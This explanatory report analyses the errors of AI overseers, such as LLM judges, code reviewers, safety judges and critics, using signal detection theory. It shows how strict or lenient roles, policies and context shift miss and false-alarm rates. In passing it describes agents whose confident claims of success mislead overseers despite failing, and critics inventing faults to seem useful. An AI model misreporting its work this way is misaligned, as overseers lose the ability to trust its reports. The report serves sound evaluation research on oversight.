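# How assigned adversarial roles change the errors of AI overseers

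## The two errors an overseer can make, and how they are measured

An AI overseer is a model, or a group of models, that decides whether another model's work is acceptable. Organisations use overseers because AI systems produce code, reports and recommendations faster than people can check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs where one language model now audits another. Developers also use overseers in training, where an automatic checker scores a model's answers and the training process reinforces whatever the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how such checkers go wrong.

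An overseer often works under an assigned role, an instruction or reward that gives it one side to take whatever the facts. Its developers may tell it to find faults, prosecute, defend or attack, hoping that it will look harder if it has a side to take. But an overseer told to find faults may simply report more of them, including faults that don't exist. To tell which has happened, one has to count two kinds of error separately and then ask what change in the overseer would produce those counts.

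### Four outcomes and four rates

Take a model that reviews code. Another model submits changes to a program, and some of the changes contain a bug. The reviewer either flags a change, which is its verdict that there is a problem, or passes it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Change is flawed | hit | miss |
| Change is sound | false alarm | correct pass |

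Psychologists call the last of these a correct rejection, as in *Beyond detection rate*, which introduces the subject for research on sustained attention. The term can be confusing where "reject" means "flag". A miss lets a bug into the program, while a false alarm sends good code back for unnecessary repairs and takes up the time of whoever has to sort it out.

The rates follow from the counts:

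- hit rate, H = hits / (hits + misses)
- miss rate = misses / (hits + misses) = 1 − H
- false-alarm rate, F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The denominators matter. H and the miss rate are shares of the flawed work, F is a share of the sound work, and precision is a share of the flags. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate together make up the overseer's operating point. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are flawed. With b for the base rate,

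precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

When flaws are rare (b is small), most work is sound, so false alarms can outnumber hits even if the false-alarm rate F is modest.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint or uncertain stimuli. It assumes that an observer gets some amount of evidence from each item, which for an overseer is evidence of a problem. Flawed items tend to show more evidence of a problem than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, since a clumsy function that works can look worse than an elegant one with a bug. The overseer flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

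In the simplest version both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Take that spread as the unit of length, and put zero halfway between the two averages. Two numbers now describe the overseer completely. Its sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages, so that sound work centres on −d'/2 and flawed work on +d'/2. Its criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Write z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution: z(p) is the point with a share p of the distribution below it, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. The share of flawed items to the right of the threshold then satisfies z(H) = d'/2 − c, and the share of sound items satisfies z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives

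d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A d' of zero means the overseer cannot tell flawed work from sound work. A negative c means it flags work readily, and a positive c means it needs a lot of evidence before it flags anything.

With a language model, the evidence can be measured. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers as the evidence.

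Suppose that the code reviewer catches 90% of the flawed changes and flags 10% of the sound ones. Then d' = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. Its developers now tell it to act as a hostile examiner, which moves c to −0.5 and leaves d' unchanged. z(H) rises to 1.28 + 0.5 = 1.78, a hit rate of 96%, and z(F) rises to −1.28 + 0.5 = −0.78, a false-alarm rate of 22%. On a benchmark of buggy code, the role looks like a clear success, because misses fall from 10% to 4%.

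Here is the same reviewer on 10,000 changes at a base rate of 1%:

| | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits among 100 flawed changes | 90 | 96 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms among 9,900 sound changes | 990 | about 2,150 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 4% |

In the adversarial role, the overseer caught six more bugs but also sent back about 1,160 more sound changes. It traded one kind of error for the other rather than becoming more skilled, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does.

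The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the difference between the two. It plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. An overseer that flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything is in the top right. If an overseer has no sensitivity, its curve is the diagonal between these corners, where H = F. Greater sensitivity bows the curve towards the top left. The reviewer's two operating points (10% false alarms with 90% hits, 22% with 96%) lie on the same curve. A role that only makes an overseer readier to object moves it along its curve, whereas a role that makes it better at telling good work from bad moves it to a higher curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked flawed item gives more evidence of a problem than a randomly picked sound one. It is 0.5 for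 the diagonal and about 0.965 at a d' of 2.56.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argued for using full signal detection theory to measure language models, without treating it as an account of how they think. Researchers commonly grade a model's confidence by its calibration error, the gap between how sure it is and how often it is right. But a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, if that confidence matches its overall accuracy, and still have no ability to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Cacioli ran three small open models through 168,000 factual question-answering trials, using the average log-probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral separated its right answers from its wrong ones better,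 with a sensitivity of 1.97 against 1.39 on a variant of d' that allows the evidence for right and wrong answers to have unequal spreads. Mistral's lead is less secure than it appears, because a different grouping of the data lowers its sensitivity to between 1.45 and 1.59. Whichever model is better, the distinction is useful in practice because poor discrimination calls for better training, while a model that discriminates well but has a badly placed threshold needs only a new threshold.

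### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, equals bH + (1 − b)(1 − F). Because it combines two unknowns and a base rate into one number, different changes in a reviewer can produce the same accuracy. On a test set that is half sound and half flawed, the code reviewer with c = 0 scores 90%. As a hostile examiner, at c = −0.5, it scores 87%. If a gentler role moved c to +0.5, hits would fall to 78% and false alarms to 4%, and accuracy would again be 87%. Accuracy would also be 87% if c stayed at zero but d' dropped to 2.28 because the reviewer had become worse at the job. At a base rate of 1%, the gentle reviewer scores 96%, compared with 90% for the original, and a reviewer that passes everything scores 99%.

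Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, and varied how much detail came with each recommendation about how it had been checked. Pooled accuracy was 0.80 with no account of the checking and 0.70 with a detailed one. The detailed account made the overseers more suspicious (c went from −0.94 to −1.59) but no worse at telling errors from sound work (d' was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it). They caught at least 99% of errors in both cases, so the extra suspicion fell on sound recommendations, and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%.

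Accuracy can also stay almost the same while the mix of errors changes. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. With a plausible explanation, the models flagged 29% to 30% of the wrong answers, down from 42%. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the models also flagged fewer of the correct answers. The average change in d' was not distinguishable from zero. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), by Dong, Hu and colleagues, two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate) on a test of when to use a software tool. One seldom used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

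*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1, an average of separate scores for the two verdicts, because accuracy rewards judges that default to one verdict. Macro-F1 penalises that habit, but as a single number it cannot by itself show whether d' or c has changed.

A test set with only one kind of work has a related defect, because it can't distinguish a change in c from a change in d'. Suppose that a new role cuts the code reviewer's false alarms from 10% to 4%, and the developers have tested it only on sound code. The role may have moved c to +0.5 and lowered the hit rate to 78%, or it may have raised d' to 3.56 and the hit rate to 96%. Testing only flawed code leaves the same ambiguity, since a rise in hits from 90% to 96% could come from a sharper reviewer or from the hostile examiner with its 22% false alarms.

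In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to find errors in worked solutions to mathematics problems, with a completed audit and repair of a different solution placed earlier in the conversation. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false-alarm rate on sound solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, across every model and wording. To interpret this fall, they also needed results on 929 flawed solutions. In the main comparison, against a conversation with no earlier exchange, the false-alarm rate of one model, Ministral-3-14B, fell from 69% to 63%, and its hit rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. These rates give a change in c from about −1.18 to −1.02, with d' almost unchanged at 1.37 and 1.40. The model flagged fewer solutions, but nothing suggests it became much better at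 telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

### Where the model strains

The formulas assume equal spreads. Cacioli tested this by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds, which should give a straight line with a slope of 1, and found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. The evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. This may not hold when a model judges someone else's work, but if it did, the formulas would overstate how well strict roles discriminate. For example, if sound work varies more than flawed work in the proportion that corresponds to a slope of 0.6, the code reviewer could again start at 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Lowering the threshold until false alarms reach 22% would then raise hits to 98%. The simple formula would give a d' of about 2.9, which looks like better discrimination even though only the threshold has moved. Graded answers help because they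 trace the whole ROC curve instead of one point on it. Laubrock therefore computed sensitivity from the area under such a curve.

Rates near 0 or 1 cause another problem, since z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation*, an experiment on human vision, applied it in this form. The corrected d' depends partly on the number of items in the test. An overseer that flags every flawed item and 10% of the sound ones gets a d' of about 3.8 with 100 items of each kind, and about 4.6 with 1,000. The d' values reported by Chen and colleagues are based on hit rates of 99% or more, so small differences between them mean little.

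Manipulating only the bias can also change d' slightly. Laubrock told models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should move only the criterion. Across 72 comparisons, c changed by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14, and the change in d' was statistically reliable in 28 of them. In 24 comparisons c could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Cacioli found that a prompt asking for caution barely shifted the criterion and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, and that temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output, changed both. So if a role shifts c by a whole unit and d' by a tenth, that is not good evidence of sharper judgement. In the design that Mazaheri and Mazaheri used, a real but small gain in sensitivity could just as easily go unnoticed, because the standard error of a change in d' is exactly twice that of a change in c.

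Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion c calculated from simple right-or-wrong labels is relative to the mix of examples in that test, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular word, so an overseer that seems strict may just tend to say "reject". When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting, they found that most of the apparent reluctance in four of 16 models came from a preference for saying "No".

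### What different papers call positive

Here a flag is the positive verdict, as it is for Chen and colleagues and for Mazaheri and Mazaheri. Much of the literature does the reverse and treats acceptance as positive. In the debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where models argue over an answer before a judge, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge endorses. That is a miss. Gupta and Joshi use the term in the same way for a checker that rewards an incorrect response, and so does *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) for a verifier that accepts one. From here on, all figures appear in the flag-is-positive form. The conversion runs as follows:

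| Where acceptance is positive | Here |
|---|---|
| false-positive rate | miss rate |
| false-negative rate | false-alarm rate |
| specificity (share of wrong answers rejected) | hit rate |
| sensitivity or recall (share of correct answers accepted) | 1 − false-alarm rate |
| precision | share of passed items that are sound |
| d' | d', unchanged |
| c | −c |

For instance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works with a judge whose specificity is 0.7 and whose sensitivity is 0.9, so its miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. High precision does not rule out frequent false alarms. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers of mathematics answers with a precision of at least 0.99, which means that nearly everything they accept is correct. Yet in one audit that they describe, 38.5% of the rejected responses were also correct.

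In this report, "sensitivity" always means d', although in medicine and machine learning it usually means the share of positives that a test finds. In signal detection theory, a "conservative" criterion requires stronger evidence for a "yes". When "yes" means flagging the work, a conservative overseer is therefore lenient, although in everyday speech a conservative reviewer is strict. Cai and colleagues count acceptance as "yes", and found that plausible explanations moved c by −0.39 to −0.45. Because this report counts a flag as "yes", the same shift here is +0.39 to +0.45, towards flagging less.

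## Telling a single overseer to be strict or lenient

The simplest assigned role is a sentence or two in the prompt telling an overseer to be strict or lenient. Whether this helps depends partly on the errors the overseer already makes. Telling it to be strict may help if it passes too much, but will make it worse if it already flags too much.

### The lean before any instruction

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the baseline judgments of 27 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The models checked 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs through the screen. Each model received the agent's own text for every step and the last five screenshots, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. By these labels,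 57% of the runs were failures.

Of the 27 overseers, 23 leaned towards passing runs, with a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. Across all 27, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one, and accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors. This happened despite a strict rule in the prompt that even a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the environment.

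The published rates are enough to work out d' and c for each model. Here are five of them, on the full set and on a harder subset of 284 runs, drawn mostly from those that had divided the human annotators:

| Overseer | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | d', hard set | c, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4-8 | 90% | 11% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 88% | 20% | 3% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
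| Claude-Haiku-4-5 | 85% | 13% | 19% | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 31% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69% | 54% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

On the hard set, Opus is more accurate than Sonnet (70% against 59%), but its sensitivity (d') is no higher. The two differ mainly in their criterion. Qwen3-VL-30B looks as sensitive as either on the full set, but this d' estimate is very rough because its 0.2% false-alarm rate represents only one falsely flagged run.

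On the hard set, miss rates rise steeply, but so do false-alarm rates, from 3% to 9% for Sonnet and from 9% to 30% for Opus. Sun and colleagues describe the leniency as widening here, but an overseer that had started to demand more evidence before flagging would raise fewer false alarms. More likely, the failed runs in this subset look more like successes. Since c is measured from the midpoint between sound and flawed work, it can rise when flawed work becomes harder to recognise, even if the overseer's threshold stays the same. The drop in d' is the more important change.

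Many of the overseer's errors seem to come from the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, whereas changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead an overseer even when the screenshots show that it failed. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling the overseer to explicitly verify completion might help, but they did not test this.

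Training Qwen3.5-9B as an overseer raised its accuracy on the full set from 77% to 86%. Its miss rate fell from 40% to 14%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 13%. By the equal-spread formulas, c moved from 1.0 to almost zero and d' went from 2.5 to 2.2. The gain in accuracy therefore came from removing the bias that c measures, with no sign of sharper discrimination. Changing the criterion can still be worthwhile if the old one was badly placed.

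Other overseers start out strict. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's mathematics task, Ministral-3-14B flagged 69% of sound solutions before any manipulation, and Chen and colleagues' overseers of restaurant recommendations began at a c of −0.94. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the task and how much from the prompt. Chen and colleagues had already given their overseers a mild role by telling them that they were independent quality-control reviewers, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that they should check its claims against the evidence.

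### A gate that did not read its judge

A high miss rate does not always mean the overseer is lenient. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each test conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. Human reviewers then read the transcripts and found nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the automatic system had caught two. In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects and the gate had flagged none. The title's "one in five" is a rough pooled estimate of about 18%.

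The model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, although these figures make it look extremely lenient. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. The scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The gate ignored the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or gave no response, or if a fixed automatic check failed, so telling the model to be stricter would not have changed which conversations passed.

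Connecting the notes to the gate would not necessarily give a good overseer either, because a gate that now flags nothing could start flagging far too much. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 in total. If that sample is typical, a careful reader would notice a defect in about 20% of conversations, but the model wrote notes on 57%. At most about a third of its notes could then be correct. This is only a rough bound, because the annotators probably missed some defects and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the false-alarm rate.

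### Strict and lenient personas

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested five small open models, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, under six personas: strict, lenient, industry, logic, safety and helpfulness. The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. Each model saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to call the solution correct or incorrect. It answered either within 10 tokens (a few words) or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. Each combination of model, persona and token budget produced 64,824 judgements.

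| Overseer and token budget | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 10 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8,192 | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, 10 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, 8,192 | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 10 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 10 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, 10 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about ten points at the short budget, and the strict one lowered Phi-4-mini's by about twelve at the long budget. Laddha and colleagues examined the errors behind both drops. LLaMA, told to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini, told to be strict and given room to reason, second-guessed correct answers. Both patterns fit a shift in the criterion for accepting an answer. But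 the results for each persona are accuracies, without separate miss and false-alarm rates, so the models may also have become worse at the task.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that personas have little effect on the best overseers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across all six personas at the short budget. But accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, because it hardly changes when the criterion moves slightly from its best position. For the code reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, on an evenly split test set, moving c from 0 to −0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, while misses fall from 10% to 8.4% and false alarms rise from 10% to 11.9%. The stable accuracies rule out large one-sided shifts like LLaMA's, but not smaller ones that could matter in a system that handles millions of items.

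Qwen3-4B was unusual in that all six personas, including both strict and lenient, raised its accuracy at the short budget. In the simple single-threshold model, accuracy rises to one peak and then falls as the threshold moves, so moving it in opposite directions from the same starting point can't improve accuracy both ways. Either one of the two personas didn't move the threshold in the direction its name implies, or adding any persona changed how well the model did the task. A neutral persona of similar length would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Longer reasoning also had no consistent effect. It widened the gap between the best and worst personas from 1.1 to 11.7 points for Phi-4-mini, but narrowed it from 10.5 to 6.2 for LLaMA.

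Mazaheri and Mazaheri did include a neutral comparison when they screened models for their main experiment. They added one sentence to the request to find errors in a mathematics solution. In the lenient version, they told the model that such solutions seldom contain subtle errors and that reviewers get far more criticism for a harmless flag than for a miss. This cut false alarms by 13.9 percentage points on Ministral-3-14B and by 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B, while the fall of 1.8 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could have been chance. A strict sentence raised false alarms on this last model by 12.3 points, but a plain restatement of the task raised them by 6.8, so more than half of the apparent effect of strictness might come from adding any sentence. None of the three sentences measurably changed the false-alarm rates of two models from Google's Gemma family. Since the screening used only error-free solutions,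 it shows that instructions can change the false-alarm rate by a lot, but not how they affect misses or d'.

### Stricter rules and longer prompts

A developer can also write the strictness into the rules the overseer applies. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave overseers a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, but the strict one said the agent "must not" do things that the lenient one said it "should avoid". The strict policy also counted any violation, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations.

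Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% of Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, the lowest and highest rates among the five models. The rate for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, was 59%. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe, the direction the lenient policy called for.

This differs from telling an overseer to be lenient about a fixed question, because a lenient policy changes which actions count as violations. When an overseer changes its verdict, both verdicts may be right, so one cannot treat the changes as errors or calculate a shift in c from them. The dataset has separate human labels under strict and lenient standards, and Weng and colleagues drew their main sample so that the two labels disagreed for half of the cases. If the 200 cases used here kept that balance, an overseer that followed the human labels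 exactly would change about half of its verdicts. DeepSeek would then have changed its verdict in at least a fifth of all cases even though the human label stayed the same, and Haiku would have kept its verdict in a similar share even though the human label changed.

Weng and colleagues also rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. One rewrite moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. This changed up to 9.1 percentage points more of DeepSeek's verdicts than running the identical prompt again. The largest excess for any model and rewrite was 10.4 points, while GPT-5.6-sol had none. The real change of policy had several times the effect, so Weng and colleagues overstate their results when they write that overseers respond with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes. Still,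 ten points is about as much as LLaMA lost under the worst lenient persona. A test of a strict prompt against a neutral one therefore also needs a reworded neutral prompt, to show how much of the difference is due to wording alone.

A longer prompt can make an overseer stricter even if it includes no instruction to be strict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 designs combining ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. The overseers checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the known correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and prompt length made little difference to it. But the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The longest prompt added classification rules,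 a reasoning procedure and more examples.

That measure, the share of errors that are misses, is easily mistaken for a miss rate. At 96.5% accuracy, an overseer makes about 21 errors in 600 answers. A leniency of 81.3% means about 17 misses and 4 false alarms, and 52.4% means about 11 and 10. The drop therefore reflects about six fewer misses and six more false alarms. If half of the answers were wrong, the criterion c would have fallen by about 0.3 and the sensitivity d' from about 3.8 to 3.6. The changes are much the same if two-thirds were wrong. This looks like a shift of criterion, although with so few errors a small loss of sensitivity could easily go unnoticed.

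Changing only the model altered leniency by 23 points on average, compared with 18 for prompt length and 2 for reasoning effort. On answers that nearly all designs classified alike, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false alarm and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a miss. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's misses may partly reflect a bias towards a related model's answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed, so a mistake that almost all the overseers shared would count as correct.

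### Context that moves the criterion

An overseer's strictness can change even when its instructions stay the same. In an experiment on restaurant recommendations, Chen and colleagues varied only the labels on the evidence and the procedural trace, which listed the steps that the recommending model claimed to have taken. Overseers saw no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or a detailed walkthrough that also claimed to have rechecked one requirement. For flawed recommendations, the rechecked requirement was the one that the restaurant violated. Five overseers judged 19 tasks, each in a sound and a flawed version, three times under every condition, for 4,551 usable judgements.

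When the evidence had no labels, a confident account raised false alarms from 39% to 60%, with little change in d', rather than making overseers gullible as one might expect. The four-step summary alone raised them to 50%, and adding a claim of rechecking to the detailed walk had no further effect. The review that exposed the flaw was always visible, so the experiment does not show how a persuasive trace would affect overseers when the error is hidden.

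The evidence that sensitivity held steady rests on very few misses. The overseer missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations with no trace, and none with the detailed trace. A single miss with the detailed trace would have reduced d' in that condition from 2.66 to about 2.3.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between models:

| Overseer | False alarms, no trace | False alarms, most elaborate trace | The same trace, with labelled evidence |
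|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma's results closely fit a shift in criterion. Its hit rate rose from about 95% to 100% along with its false alarms, and its d' went from roughly 1.9 to 2.2. For Qwen, the published values of c imply that it caught every flawed recommendation with or without the trace, and that its d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. It ended up rejecting all of the flawed work and 96% of the sound work, so it hardly distinguished between them. It is impossible to determine whether Qwen lost sensitivity or only moved its threshold very far, because its hit rate had no room to rise.

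The overseers' stated reasons point to two causes of false alarms, one of which is unlabelled evidence. Two language models sorted the reasons behind all 934 false alarms, and human annotators checked a sample. When the evidence had no labels, about 60% of false alarms cited an inability to tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated this reason and cut the number of false alarms from 592 to 342. The labels gave the overseers information they had lacked, so the improvement need not mean that they became more lenient. With the most elaborate trace, the labels reduced Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65% while it still caught every error, which raises its calculated d' from 0.7 to 2.0.

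In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement as violated when no review confirmed it. This is closer to a strict criterion in the ordinary sense of demanding proof that the work is sound. In most of the others, the overseer cited evidence that it interpreted as counting against the restaurant. These explanations are the models' own reports and may not describe what produced the verdicts. After labelling, more detailed traces still increased the false alarm rate, from 25% to 65% for Qwen and from 5% to 30% for Gemma.

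A person could not use Qwen's confidence scores to filter out its mistakes. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a person could at least have its less confident rejections rechecked.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when the extra strictness would be worthwhile. Going from no trace to a detailed one lowered the miss rate by 1.4 percentage points and raised the false-alarm rate by 21. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, these changes balance if a miss is 21/1.4 = 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio depends on the four misses mentioned above, about three of them Gemma's. Two more would have lowered it to 10, and two fewer would have raised it to 30. If only 10% of the items were flawed, instead of half, there would be nine sound items for every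 flawed one, and the ratio would be 9 × 15 = 135.

In the audit-repair experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, false alarms shifted in the opposite direction, falling by up to 11.5 points when the models had already repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. Most of the earlier audits by the two Qwen models had found nothing wrong, so the models may have been continuing the tone of the conversation. Ministral's results count against this explanation, because an earlier audit of a solution that really was flawed reduced its false alarms by a further 4 to 6 points. Removing the repair but keeping the audit showed that neither part accounted for the effect on every model.

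The evidence for a change of criterion here is about as good as this literature offers. Across three models and five wordings, c moved towards flagging less in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the shifts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the changes in d' did, but 13 of the 15 were slightly positive, so a small improvement remains possible. Mazaheri and Mazaheri then let the two Qwen models reason at length before answering, which cut their initial false-alarm rates from around 20% to 6%. The earlier repair still moved c by 0.06 to 0.09, while d' changed by less than 0.01.

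The shift was probably useful here. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 plainly mistaken and most of the others defensible on a stricter reading. Other models may not shift in the same direction. On Gemma-4-31B, one of the two models that had not responded to the strict and lenient sentences, the earlier repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

In a further set of conditions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri told the models that either the same model or another one would have to correct the solution after the audit. On the two Qwen models, 13 of the changes in d' were statistically reliable, all of them losses. This is the clearest case among these experiments of an instruction making an overseer worse at telling sound work from flawed. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about three percentage points higher when it had to make a repair only if it reported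 an error than when it had to make one regardless, so the instruction did not simply discourage flags that would create more work.

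## Critics prompted or trained to find faults

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer and reports them to a judge or a person. An overseer that only gives a verdict can simply approve the work, but a critic that reports no faults seems not to have done its job. An invented fault avoids that impression as well as a real one. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model names three specific flaws in its own answer. With nothing external to check against, the model may name three matters of style instead of real problems.

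If any reported fault counts as a flag, a critic that must always name three faults will flag every piece of sound work, a false-alarm rate of 100%. Allowing it to report no faults can lower this rate, but a long search can still produce many false alarms. For example, if a critic checks a sound 20-step proof and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting to each step, the chance that it objects to at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

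A critic may correctly judge that work is flawed but cite a fault that isn't there and miss the real one. If only the verdict is scored, this counts as a hit, even though the criticism doesn't help whoever has to repair the work.

### Asking a code reviewer to explain and repair

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a Python function should do and either a correct or a buggy implementation. Without running the code, the models had to decide whether it met the description. With the shortest prompt, they answered only yes or no. A second prompt also requested a short explanation. The full prompt requested a verdict and, if it was "no", a specific explanation and corrected code.

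These are the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks. The values of d' and c follow from the published rates, with the log-linear correction:

| Reviewer | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, full prompt | Misses, verdict only | Misses, full prompt | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% | 2.6 to 2.1 | −0.6 to −1.7 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% | 2.6 to 2.7 | −0.6 to −1.0 |
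| Gemini-2.0-flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% | 2.0 to 2.0 | −0.4 to −0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% | 1.8 to 1.7 | −0.6 to −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% | 0.8 to 0.5 | −0.6 to −1.3 |

All five reviewers flagged code more readily, but none became clearly better at telling buggy code from correct code. GPT-4o's d', a measure of that ability, fell, but the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o had no misses under the full prompt. The extra bugs caught did not justify the extra false alarms. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, GPT-4o missed only 19 buggy programs when it gave a bare verdict, so the full prompt could prevent at most 19 misses, while false alarms rose from 184 to 451. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms, Llama under the full prompt rejected 78% of the correct programs and 70% of the buggy ones, which is no better than guessing.

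These prompts asked for the verdict first, so unless a model reasoned before answering, writing the explanation could not have affected its verdict. The request itself seems to have made the difference. Most of the full prompt describes what to do with code that fails, which may suggest that the code probably does fail. Jin and Chen did not test which words were responsible, and the effect did not appear in every case. When Mistral had to add an explanation but no repair, it rejected slightly fewer correct programs on HumanEval (31%) and passed more buggy ones (15%).

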